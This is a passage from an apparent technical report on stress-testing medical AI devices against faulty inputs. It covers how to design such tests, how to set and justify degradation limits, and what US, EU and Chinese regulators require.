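One solution is a covering array, a short list of runs in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once. Sixteen runs are enough for three or four faults at four levels each. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, supports this approach with evidence that one or two factors cause most software failures. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that failures in medical device software involved one to four factors. These findings concern ordinary software bugs,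 which a run either triggers or doesn't. A model's accuracy can decline gradually as faults accumulate, so the case for testing only pairs is weaker for AI.

Testers can also predict a model's accuracy under untested combinations of faults. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) starts with a check for independence. If a model is right 90% of the time under one fault and 80% under another, independent effects would make it right 72% of the time under both (0.9 × 0.8). If the measured accuracy matches, the tester can estimate accuracy under larger combinations by multiplying. If it doesn't, the paper's software learns from all the tests with one or two faults and predicts the results for three or four.

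On photographs, road signs and short texts, this method cut the number of model runs by 60–80%, with errors below 7 points on average across groups of tests. But when all three faults were severe, the error reached 10.9 points. That is too large for deciding whether a model meets a 5-point limit, though the method can still help choose which combinations to run next.

*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) searches for the combinations of faults that reduce performance most while keeping the input close to the original. The worst realistic cases included combinations of up to four faults. Finding all of these cases required testing between 36% and 89% of the 1,296 possible combinations, so the search sometimes saved little testing. A hospital's logs of which faults occur together are a better guide to realism than similarity to the original record.

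Two inputs that can substitute for each other would both look unimportant when masked separately. Masking them together shows whether the model needs at least one of them. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* did this with a model that predicts death within 30 days for intensive-care patients. Removing both the radiology text and the ECG measurements changed the AUROC by only 0.0004, because the model relied almost entirely on other data. Such a result justifies skipping further combinations of the two, but it does not show that the model performs well when the data it does use are faulty.

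### Average, worst case and likelihood

A tester with many results may want to summarise them in one number. Suppose the alert loses 4 points when some lactate results are missing, which happens on 25% of days, and 20 points when the analyser is down, which happens on 5% of days.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the stress tests | (4 + 20) / 2 | 12 points |
| Worst case | Highest loss | 20 points |
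| Likelihood-weighted | 0.25 × 4 + 0.05 × 20 | 2 points |

The average is the easiest measure to manipulate. Adding three tests that cause no loss would lower it from 12 to 4.8 points, just under a 5-point limit, without any change to the model. The likelihood-weighted loss estimates the harm over a year, but it can hide how dangerous the model is on particular days. Here, half of the weighted loss comes from the 5% of days when the analyser is down.

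The worst-case loss reveals that danger, but it depends on how severe a fault the tester chose. It also tends to be too high when there are many tests. If ten conditions all had a true loss of 4 points, each measured with an independent standard error of 1.25 points, the highest measured loss would average about 5.9 points.

*PHOEBI* (2026), a test of software that identifies bacteria under a microscope, shows how the choice of summary can affect a design decision. Correcting the images for uneven lighting lowered one method's score by 0.30 points on normal images. The method lost 13.6 points on images with dark edges when they were left uncorrected, but no lighting fault lowered its score by more than 0.9 points after correction. The correction is clearly worthwhile if the summary is the worst-case loss, but if losses are weighted by how often each fault occurs, it is worthwhile only when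 such dark edges appear in more than about 2% of images.

The plan already requires a pass under each condition, so the tester can give the likelihood-weighted loss as extra information.

### Passing every test

If a model has to pass every test to be approved, no correction for the number of tests is needed to guard against false approval. A model whose true loss is exactly at the limit under one condition has about a 2.5% chance of passing that test, and the other tests can only lower its chance of approval. Running many tests usually increases the risk of a false positive, so statisticians make each test stricter. That risk would arise here if passing any one test were enough. With ten independent tests, a model at the limit on all ten would then have a 22% chance of approval (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

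Requiring a model to pass every test can reject good models. A sound model with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35% chance of passing all ten (0.9¹⁰). Even with two requirements, the chance drops noticeably. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* plans for sensitivity and specificity together by multiplying their chances of success, so two chances of 90% become 81%.

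Stress tests that reuse the same patients are not independent, because a sample that happens to favour the model will usually help it on several tests at once. The chance of passing all ten tests therefore probably lies between 35% and 90%. For an 80% chance of passing ten independent tests, the manufacturer needs an almost 98% chance on each, which requires about 50% more patients than a 90% chance. It can also limit the pass-or-fail tests to conditions that matter clinically and report the rest as exploratory, provided it specifies that division in the plan beforehand.

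### Subgroups too small for a firm answer

A model can stay within its limit overall but lose much more performance in one group of patients. This is hard to check because subgroups contain few cases. Warren and colleagues had 723 cancers, but 25 of their 29 subgroups had fewer than 300. Among the 35 cancers imaged on Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 points lower with the AI, a difference of two cancers. The 95% interval ran from 14.3 points lower to no difference, so the true loss could be zero or serious.

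Some subgroups are too small to pass even if they lose no flags. Suppose 40 of the 500 sepsis patients are on dialysis and none of their flags change under stress. The simple formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. Tango's interval, a method that Hengelbrock and colleagues describe, gives an upper bound of 8.8 points on the loss. With a 5-point limit, a subgroup needs at least 73 patients with sepsis to pass.

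Even a small subgroup can show a large loss. If 10 of the 40 dialysis patients lost their flag and none gained one, the loss would be 25 points, with a lower bound of about 12, which would be a clear failure.

The plan should allow a subgroup's result to be within the limit, beyond it or undetermined. It should name the few subgroups that have to pass, such as patients with poor circulation, whose fingertip oxygen readings are less reliable. The manufacturer then collects enough cases for those groups, from several hospitals if necessary. Requiring every subgroup to pass would reject nearly all sound models, since a model with a 90% chance of passing each of 29 independent tests would pass them all only about 5% of the time. For an undetermined subgroup, the manufacturer should publish the interval for its performance loss and the number of patients, so that a hospital treating many such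 patients can decide whether to run its own test before using the model.

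## Choosing the degradation limit

With missing lactate values, the invented sepsis alert failed under a limit of 5 points but would have passed under a limit of 7. A manufacturer or regulator can derive the limit in several ways, which give very different limits for the same device.

### A fixed drop for every device

The simplest rule is one limit for all devices, such as a 5-point drop in performance. Manufacturers know the target before they start, buyers can compare devices, and nobody can argue for a wider limit after a poor result.

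However, the harm from a 5-point loss depends on the device. In a sepsis model, it leaves 25 more patients with sepsis unflagged over 5,000 admissions. The same loss in a model that reminds staff to book routine eye checks could do little harm, because the next reminder would reach most of the patients it missed.

The limit is also of little use unless it states how severe the fault is. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) tested 40 models that interpret medical images and text, and found that most performed well with mild image faults, but their performance collapsed at the next level of severity. A model could therefore pass or fail a 5-point limit depending on the level tested. The models also stayed confident as their accuracy fell, so users would get little warning.

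A limit on lost accuracy can miss other failures, such as slow results. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) compared a model running on a graphics processor and on an ordinary processor. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on both, but the ordinary processor exceeded the limit of 100 milliseconds per result by 65%. A device that needs ten results a second would be unusable with the ordinary processor, although it would pass almost any limit on lost accuracy.

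### A performance floor

The performance floors for IDx-DR, the retinopathy system that was the first autonomous AI diagnostic device authorised by the FDA, are easy to misread. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* set goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the statistical test only had to rule out values below 75% and 77.5%. The higher figures were the performance the researchers assumed when planning the trial, and they also reflected regulatory requirements.

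AEYE-DS, a later system for the same task, had different goals. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of it, the first of which appears below.

| System | Measure | Goal | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Sensitivity | 85% (had to rule out 75%) | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| IDx-DR | Specificity | 82.5% (had to rule out 77.5%) | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
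| AEYE-DS | Sensitivity | 82% | 93.0% | 83.3–97.2% |
| AEYE-DS | Specificity | 87% | 91.4% | 88.2–93.7% |

The confidence interval for IDx-DR's sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial did not prove that its sensitivity exceeds 85%. To prove that, the system would have had to detect about 90% of the 198 patients with the disease.

The effect of rejected images also depends on which figure is used. If the 10 participants with the disease whose images were rejected are counted as missed cases, IDx-DR's sensitivity falls to 173/208, or 83%. That is below the goal of 85%, but the device would still have passed the actual test, which required the lower confidence bound to be above 75%.

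Neither paper derives the floors from the harm of a missed case. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for the manufacturer, call 90% the meaningful threshold for diagnostic performance, but their own goal for sensitivity was 82%.

A floor also permits a large fall in performance. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had found 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset, about 10 points more than in the trial. The trial also used a stricter reference standard and newly trained photographers, so the gap reflects more than a loss of robustness. But a floor of 75% would have allowed the whole drop and another 12 points.

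### Combining a drop and a floor

A limit on the drop has the opposite weakness, because it rewards a poor starting level. Many schemes therefore use both limits. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, a framework for automated checks under the EU's AI Act, write the combination as a formula:

Required level = max(floor, baseline − tolerated drop)

With a floor of 80% and a tolerated drop of 5 points, the requirements for sensitivity would be:

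| Sensitivity on clean data | Required with the drop only | Required with the floor only | Required with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 82% | 77% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 65% | 80% | 80% |

The last model fails before anyone adds a fault to its data.

The baseline in this formula is the performance the provider claims in its technical documentation, so a provider could loosen the requirement by claiming less. If it claimed 86% for a model that reaches 95%, the required level would fall from 90% to 81%. Using the performance measured on clean data as the baseline prevents this.

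Paul and Nandy require the provider to record all three inputs with their sources, so that an assessor can challenge them. They tested the framework on a financial advice chatbot and a marketing tool, not on a medical device. They acknowledge that their thresholds rest on expert judgement, and the formula doesn't include a method for choosing the two numbers it combines.

### A limit from net benefit

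Net benefit links the limit to the consequences for patients by weighing missed cases against false alarms:

Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, n the number of patients, and p the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. A doctor who would treat a patient with a 5% risk of sepsis accepts 19 unnecessary treatments for every necessary one. Each false positive therefore counts 1/19 as much as a true positive.

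At p = 5%, the sepsis alert on clean data compares as follows with treating all 5,000 patients, 500 of whom have sepsis:

Alert: 425/5,000 − 900/5,000 × 1/19 = 0.0755

Treating everyone: 500/5,000 − 4,500/5,000 × 1/19 = 0.0526

Treating nobody scores 0. The alert's lead over treating everyone is worth about 114 extra true positives without any extra false alarms.

If a fault lowers specificity to 75%, the alert beats treating everyone only while its sensitivity stays above 64.5%. That limit would allow sensitivity to fall by more than 20 percentage points. If treatment becomes worthwhile only at a risk of 10%, treating everyone has a net benefit of 0 and the minimum sensitivity drops to 25%. A program that flagged a random quarter of patients would also have a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 75%.

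"Better than no model" is therefore a weak limit, and the choice of comparator matters more than the formula. The next table shows the sensitivity the alert needs, at 75% specificity, to match each of three comparators. The second comparator is a hypothetical bedside score that the hospital already uses, with 75% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| Comparator | Sensitivity needed at p = 5% | Sensitivity needed at p = 10% |
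|---|---|---|
| Treating everyone | 64.5% | 25% |
| Existing bedside score | 77.4% | 80% |
| The alert itself on clean data | 87.4% | 90% |

If the alert would replace the bedside score, the second row applies. Below that sensitivity, patients would be better off if staff kept the score. The last row shows the sensitivity needed to avoid any loss. Sensitivity would have to rise to make up for the fall in specificity.

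Net benefit can also settle trade-offs that a separate limit on each measure cannot. Suppose deleting the lactate values makes the alert miss 25 more patients but give 180 fewer false alarms. At p = 5%, avoiding those false alarms is worth as much as detecting 180/19, or about 9, patients, so the change is a clear loss. The two effects balance only when p is about 12%.

The method's weakness is that someone has to choose p. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) discusses this problem for software that detects melanoma. A developer can multiply one type of error by a factor to reflect its importance, but this assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of the health service, which some people reject on ethical grounds. Setting separate limits for missed cases and false alarms still requires this judgement, because making one limit stricter than the other also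 weighs the two errors against each other. A tester can at least show how much the result depends on p by reporting it for a range of values agreed with clinicians beforehand.

### A margin against current care

Drug trials have long faced a similar problem. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by no more than a fixed amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Regulators' guidance describes two ways to set this margin. One is to preserve part of the standard treatment's advantage over placebo, typically at least half. The other is to use the smallest difference that would matter clinically. The trial should use the narrower of the two margins.

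The first idea applies to AI if "no model" replaces placebo. At p = 5%, the sepsis alert's advantage over treating everyone is 0.0229. If specificity stays at 80%, sensitivity can fall by 11.4 points, to 73.6%, before the alert loses half of that advantage. Clinicians might well find a smaller loss unacceptable, and their figure would then become the limit.

A margin against current care is useful because it shows whether patients would be worse off with the device. But current care can be poor or hard to measure. The IDx-DR paper cites three studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. A device that had to come within 5 percentage points of the ophthalmologists would need a sensitivity of anywhere from 28% to 68%, depending on the study. Also requiring a fixed minimum performance prevents a weak comparator from making the limit meaningless.

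Experience with drugs suggests that investigators often set margins too wide. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined 174 non-inferiority trials. Among the 112 with a yes/no outcome, the median margin was 10 percentage points, and the standard treatment succeeded in 82% of patients on average. A new treatment could fail in 28% of patients instead of 18% and still stay within the margin.

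To find out how well such margins protect patients, they simulated each trial 10,000 times, keeping its real sample size and margin but drawing the new treatment's true effect at random. They then counted how many of the treatments that passed were truly worse than the standard. They did this under three assumptions about how many of the tested treatments are worse.

| Assumption | Worse treatments among all tested | Worse treatments among those that passed |
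|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 50% | 36% |
| Moderate | 69% | 52% |
| Pessimistic | 84% | 68% |

These are averages across the trials. Under the moderate assumption, a treatment accepted in the median trial had a 56% chance of being worse, and the chance was above half in 64% of trials. It was lower in trials that measured deaths, with a median of 41% against 58% for the rest. Industry funding made no difference, and margins did not become stricter over the period studied.

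In these results, "worse" includes treatments that are only trivially worse. Gladstone and Vach cite two reviews in which new treatments in non-inferiority trials were, on average, about as good as the standard ones, so the optimistic assumption may be the most realistic. To protect against a particular field doing worse, they propose a third margin that keeps the chance of accepting a worse treatment below half under the moderate assumption. For a standard treatment that succeeds in 90% of patients, this margin would be about 4 percentage points in a trial of about 1,400 patients.

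Wide margins are probably riskier in stress tests than in drug trials. A new drug may be better or worse than the old one, but the tester worsens a model's inputs on purpose, so its true performance usually falls. A 10-point limit would allow many models to pass despite real losses of several points. Small accepted losses can also accumulate if each approved product becomes the comparator for the next, an effect that drug researchers call bio-creep.

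### A limit from hazard analysis

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, treats risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. The manufacturer sets criteria for acceptable risk and checks each hazard against them. To get a degradation limit, it can work backwards from the acceptable rate of harm:

Harms per admission = share with sepsis × share of days with the fault × loss of sensitivity × chance that a missed flag causes serious harm

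Suppose the manufacturer accepts 2 serious harms per 100,000 admissions from each fault, and a missed flag causes serious harm in 2% of cases because staff usually notice the sepsis anyway. If some lactate results are missing on 25% of days, the limit for that fault is 4 points:

0.00002 / (0.10 × 0.25 × 0.02) = 0.04

This is the only method so far that gives a different limit for each fault, and the manufacturer has to consider what happens after a missed flag. But the chance of harm is often little more than a guess, and the limit depends directly on it. If a missed flag causes harm in 4% of cases, the limit halves to 2 points.

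The method also allows large performance losses when faults are rare. For an analyser that breaks down on 5% of days, the same calculation allows a loss of 20 points. Sensitivity on those days would be 65%, which a floor of 80% would rule out. The standard does not set the acceptable rate of harm, so two manufacturers can follow it and reach different limits.

### A stated failure probability

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certification process in which a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes that the system must withstand. A tester then samples altered inputs and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate, without needing access to the model's internals. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

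The model for the degradation limit is aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Levy and Perl compare choosing the limit to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society tolerates in exchange for mobility. Engineers cannot calculate such a number, so Levy and Perl want the approval authority to decide it in public before testing starts.

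They also divide the total among different faults:

Total risk = sum of (how often each condition occurs × failure probability under that condition)

This addresses a gap in the hazard analysis above, in which ten faults could each meet their own limit but together cause ten times the accepted harm.

The testing method is less convincing than the separation of the two decisions. It assumes that the model's confidence in its best wrong answer follows a normal distribution when inputs change, which is often false for language models given text with typing errors. In one such case, the estimate was still within 0.17 percentage points of the true value. An error of that size would be acceptable for a 5-point limit, but it is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

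The number of samples needed is a further obstacle. With the formula that Levy and Perl use, estimating a failure rate to within 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples. A simpler test that allows no failures would still need 4.6 billion samples, but for a limit of 1% it would need only 459 patients. Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with a car's emergency brake and report no test of a real braking system or a medical device.

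Their method also checks only inputs that the model already classifies correctly. For the sepsis alert, it would count patients who lose a correct flag but ignore the 15% whom the alert misses on clean data. A poor but stable model could therefore receive a certificate, so this approach also needs a performance floor.

### Guard bands

The measured loss is uncertain, whichever method produces the limit. JCGM 106, an international guide on judging products by uncertain measurements, handles this uncertainty by using two limits. The tolerance limit is the worst true value that is acceptable. The acceptance limit, which is stricter, is the worst measured value that passes. The gap between them is the guard band.

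Comparing the upper confidence bound with the limit has the same effect as a guard band. For the sepsis alert, the standard error of 1.25 points gives a band 2.45 points wide, which reduces a tolerance limit of 5 points to an acceptance limit of 2.55 points.

A guard band can also cover uncertainty that the confidence interval leaves out, such as doubt about whether simulated noise resembles real noise. If the tester puts that doubt at 1 point, the combined uncertainty is √(1.25² + 1²) = 1.6 points. The guard band then grows to 3.1 points, and the largest measured loss that passes falls to 1.9 points.

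*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea outside medicine. Its models use a smartphone's magnetic sensor to estimate a person's location in a disused mine. The researchers tested the unchanged models 34 months after collecting the training data, when 53 of the 95 trained locations were no longer accessible. They measured how often a model predicted one of those 53 locations.

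Random guessing has an error rate of 55.8%. Platte and colleagues set the ceiling at half of that, 27.9%, and call the difference a guard band. The main candidate passed, as 95% of its repeated trainings had an error rate of about 20% or less. But the researchers chose the factor of one half instead of calculating it from the measurement's uncertainty. The starting point is also generous, since a model that has learned nothing would match it.

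The study is more useful for showing which uncertainties a guard band should include. Repeated trainings of the same design gave similar precision, but precision could shift by about 0.08 either way depending on which locations were in the test. A guard band based only on the repeated trainings would have been far too narrow. The medical equivalent would be repeating a test many times on one hospital's patients and ignoring how much results differ between hospitals.

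Platte and colleagues also calculate how many training runs a manufacturer needs if the limit must hold for future retrained versions as well as the locked model. With 59 runs, there is a 95% chance that at least one falls among the worst 5% that the design can produce (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.95), so the worst result can serve as a cautious estimate. An average can be badly misleading, as one design passed a test based on its average although 34 of its 77 training runs had failed completely.

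Guard bands reduce the risk of approving a bad device but increase the risk of rejecting a good one, so manufacturers have a reason to test on more patients.

### One number, many numbers or closer monitoring

These methods allow very different losses when applied to the same sepsis alert. The figures below assume that specificity stays at 80% and that treatment becomes worthwhile at a risk of 5%.

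| Basis of the limit | Largest loss of sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, for a fault on 25% of days | 4 points |
| Fixed drop | 5 points |
| Floor of 80% | 5 points |
| No worse than the existing bedside score | 10 points |
| Keep half the advantage over treating everyone | 11.4 points |
| Better than treating everyone | 22.9 points |

Some people conclude from such differences that an authority should publish one limit for all devices. Levy and Perl's argument tends to support this view, since publishing a limit would require the authority to state how much risk it accepts. The drug trials also offer some support, because investigators chose margins case by case under general principles, and many of the margins were wide.

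The same performance loss can have very different consequences, which is evidence against using a single limit. Even the two retinopathy systems, which do the same job, had different goals. In aviation, the acceptable failure probability depends on how critical each function is, so aviation is a better precedent for a published table of limits by severity of harm than for a single limit.

*Lost in Vagueness* argues for limits that fit the context and are stricter where the risk is higher. The net benefit example supports this, since changing p from 5% to 10% lowered the minimum useful sensitivity from 64.5% to 25%. This approach is risky because the manufacturer usually writes the justification and gains from a wide limit. The paper proposes combining general standards with more specific ones for each field, which would leave less room for arbitrary choices. For example, a standard for sepsis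 alerts could fix the comparator and the range of p, so that the manufacturer would have to justify only the severity levels.

A third position is to accept looser limits before approval and monitor devices more closely afterwards. The FDA has asked for views on this trade-off for generative AI. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) explains why a single test before approval is not enough, though it does not call for looser limits. Slow and expensive re-approval has discouraged updates, so outdated models have stayed in use. The paper cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data. No test before approval could have measured how the pandemic would affect the risk model for US veterans.

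But monitoring finds a loss only after it has affected patients, and González and colleagues point out that the hospital must then stop using the product until the manufacturer updates it. That is a strong reason to keep strict limits for faults that a tester can simulate beforehand, such as missing lactate values, and to rely on monitoring for changes that nobody can foresee.

Monitoring needs its own limit. González and colleagues say that neither US nor EU rules clarify what counts as deterioration, and they want manufacturers to define before approval which metrics matter, how to weigh them, how large a change is substantial and which statistical test will confirm it. Manufacturers should also decide in advance what to do if an update helps some patient groups and harms others.

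## What regulators ask for

Regulators in the United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom all expect a medical AI device to perform reliably in its intended use. None sets a general numerical limit on performance loss, so the manufacturer proposes the figures and the reviewer judges whether they are justified.

| Authority | Binding rules | Advice | Position on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
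| US: FDA | Device law, plus special controls for some device types | 2025 draft on AI devices, guidance on change plans | Test foreseeable changes in inputs, according to risk |
| EU | Medical Devices Regulation, and the AI Act once its high-risk rules apply to devices | Guidance documents and standards | Devices must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults |
| China: National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) | Registration rules | 2022 review guideline | Submit robustness results, and a stress test report if applicable |
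| UK: Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Principles shared with the FDA and Health Canada | Reliable performance, with no rule specific to AI |

### The FDA's draft guidance

In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers assess a model's robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use, to the extent that the risk from those changes warrants. This wording is broad enough to cover missing data, measurement noise and changes in clinical practice. The manufacturer still has to choose which faults to test, at what severity, and how much performance loss is acceptable, and to justify its success criteria clinically.

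The draft's advice on monitoring devices after launch gives a more specific list of possible causes of worse performance: missing values, duplicate records, mismatched data types, shifts in the patient population and changes in users' behaviour. A manufacturer could reasonably use the same list to plan its stress tests, since the FDA has already named these causes as foreseeable.

The FDA also recommends reporting results separately for each clinical site, each type of equipment (such as camera brand) and, where relevant, each level of user skill. A manufacturer that makes a performance claim for a subgroup needs enough patients in that subgroup to support the claim statistically. For other subgroups, the FDA accepts fewer patients, provided there are enough for meaningful results.

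None of this is binding, because "should" in FDA guidance marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer can take another approach if it satisfies the law. The text is also still a draft in the FDA's latest plans. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents that the agency publishes if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that on 1 October 2026 the agency moved it up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Final guidance on pulse oximeters is on the new B-list.

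### Special controls

Binding US requirements depend on how a device reaches the market. Most AI devices use the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If no comparable product exists, the manufacturer can file a De Novo request. If the FDA grants it, the agency creates a new device type and usually sets special controls, conditions that the product and every later one of its type must meet.

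One example is software that analyses videos from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera. The FDA set the controls for this type of software in December 2023. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), the FDA wrote them into the Code of Federal Regulations by a final order on 30 November 2026.

The original wording appears in FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for NaviCam ProScan*, the public summary for the first device of its type. The test data must represent the range of data sources and data quality users are likely to encounter, and must come from different sites than the data used to develop the model. The manufacturer must report objective performance measures with statistical analyses, broken down by site, patient group and imaging system.

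These controls require evidence about imperfect inputs, but they do not specify severity levels or limit the acceptable performance loss. A representative sample may also include too few bad recordings to estimate performance on them. If 2% of videos are very poor, a test on 150 patients would contain about three. A separate stress test could supply the missing evidence.

A second order, FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), covers software that takes measurements from medical images and has a predetermined change control plan, which lists future model changes that the FDA authorises together with the device. The order followed a request for software that estimates the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. It requires enough test cases from important groups, including groups defined by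 how staff acquired the images, to give a performance estimate and confidence interval for each. The labelling must also describe situations in which the device may fail or perform below its expected level, such as when image quality is poor.

That labelling rule makes stress-test results useful to hospitals. A manufacturer that has tested only good images can do little more than warn against poor ones, but measuring performance at three levels of blur lets it state where the problems begin.

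A regulator can set numerical limits for one device type without setting them for all. The FDA's special controls for integrated continuous glucose monitors, sensors that can feed readings to an insulin pump, set accuracy requirements for each range of blood glucose. For readings below 70 mg/dL, the lower 95% confidence bound on the share within 15 mg/dL of the true value must exceed 85%. The sepsis alert's test plan also compares a confidence bound with a minimum level of performance. But the FDA's rule would be harder to copy for a model that predicts sepsis, because a glucose monitor measures a single quantity that has an accepted reference test.

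The controls depend on 510(k) review, in which the FDA checks them before sale. A petition of October 2025 asked the FDA to exempt some radiology AI from this review under certain conditions. It covered four device types, including software that looks for cancer and software that moves urgent scans up the queue (AuntMinnie, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). The FDA refused in a letter of 1 April 2026. Its reasons included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, 2026). FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists a further Federal Register notice, dated September 2026, on exempting these devices, so manufacturers need to check the current position.

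AuntMinnie counts at least 255 radiology AI clearances through the 510(k) route in 2025. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release about a study led by the company's founder, reports 331 authorisations for AI devices of all kinds that year. Radiology devices cleared through 510(k) therefore made up about three quarters of the total.

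The 510(k) route allows bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance across successive products, just as non-inferiority trials do, because each cleared product can serve as the comparator for the next. A fixed minimum performance level in the special controls would stop this, because every new product would have to meet it however weak its predecessor was.

### Planned changes

Significant changes to a device, which can include retraining its model, normally need a new FDA submission. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes that the FDA has already authorised. The agency's guidance on these plans for AI devices, reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

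1. A description of each planned modification.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, including the acceptance criteria.
3. An assessment of its benefits and risks.

If a modified model misses the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the model. The protocol can include a degradation limit. For example, the sepsis alert's plan could allow yearly retraining, provided each new version passes the same missing-lactate test as the first.

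The guidance is advisory, but a special control can make parts of it binding. The imaging order requires the manufacturer to document the planned changes, the methods for testing them and their risks. The manufacturer must also tell users, in the device's labelling, that a plan exists, which changes have been made and how the device now performs.

### Software outside device review

In the United States, decision-support software that meets four legal criteria doesn't count as a medical device and needs no FDA review. The FDA issued new guidance in January 2026 on how it interprets these criteria. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), software that analyses medical images, or patterns or signals from a monitoring system, still fails the first criterion. Vital signs taken at separate moments, such as routine clinic visits, generally do not count as a pattern.

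The third criterion covers software that supports or makes recommendations to a health professional. The earlier guidance treated the urgency of the decision and the degree of automation as relevant to this criterion, but the FDA removed that discussion. The FDA also said it would not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

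These changes may let more software avoid review, but they don't settle whether the sepsis alert can. It scores patients every hour, so its readings may form a pattern. Staff must also be able to understand the basis for a recommendation, which is difficult with a large neural network. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products For General Wellness* (2026) points out that the FDA still applies this requirement whether or not the software uses AI.

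Software that falls outside device review is just as likely to encounter a missing lactate value, but no reviewer will have asked how it handles one. A hospital that buys such software has to request the stress-test results or run the tests itself.

### European Union

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation has applied since May 2021. Annex I requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. They must also reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible, which would include a broken link between the laboratory and the sepsis alert. Devices that diagnose or measure must have sufficient accuracy, precision and stability, and the manufacturer must state the limits of accuracy.

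The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. A medical AI device falls into this group if an outside body has to assess it before sale. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, this is generally true of software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Three articles of the AI Act bear directly on stress testing:

| Article | Requirement | Consequence for the test plan |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose | Set the limits before the test |
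| 13 | Give users the tested levels of accuracy and robustness, and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect them | Publish the conditions that reduce performance |
| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and resist errors, faults and inconsistencies as far as possible | Test faults in the inputs and the surroundings, and provide a fallback where needed |

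Article 9 comes closer than Article 15 to requiring a limit on performance loss, although Article 15 attracts the most attention because it mentions robustness by name. A manufacturer that chose its threshold after seeing the results would not comply with Article 9. However, the manufacturer still chooses the threshold, and the word "appropriate" gives an assessor little basis for judging it. The standards that *Lost in Vagueness* proposes would help assessors make that judgment.

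Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. These could eventually make results comparable between manufacturers, but a common method would not establish how much loss is acceptable.

Under the Act, if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider set out in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A US change control plan has a similar effect.

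Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where Article 15 would no longer apply to them directly. The obligations on a given device therefore depend on what Parliament and the Council adopt, and manufacturers should plan from the current consolidated text. The Medical Devices Regulation applies in the meantime, and a manufacturer that already sets its limits in advance will have little to change in its tests.

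### China

The NMPA published its review guideline for AI devices in 2022. Like FDA guidance, it advises applicants and reviewers but is not legally binding. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) turns the guideline into a checklist with seven themes, from the algorithm's description to the links between its requirements, code and tests.

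The checklist's verification and validation section asks applicants to report false-negative and false-positive rates, repeatability, reproducibility, robustness and speed, or other measures that apply. It also asks for a stress test and an adversarial test "if applicable", but has no severity levels or pass marks for either.

For a model whose reasoning people cannot inspect, the applicant also analyses which factors influence performance. These include the equipment and its settings, the mix of diseases and the features of the lesions. The results can lead to warnings or restrictions in the instructions for use. This analysis compares groups in the test data, so it can show that a model does worse on one brand of scanner, but not how a fault absent from the data would affect it.

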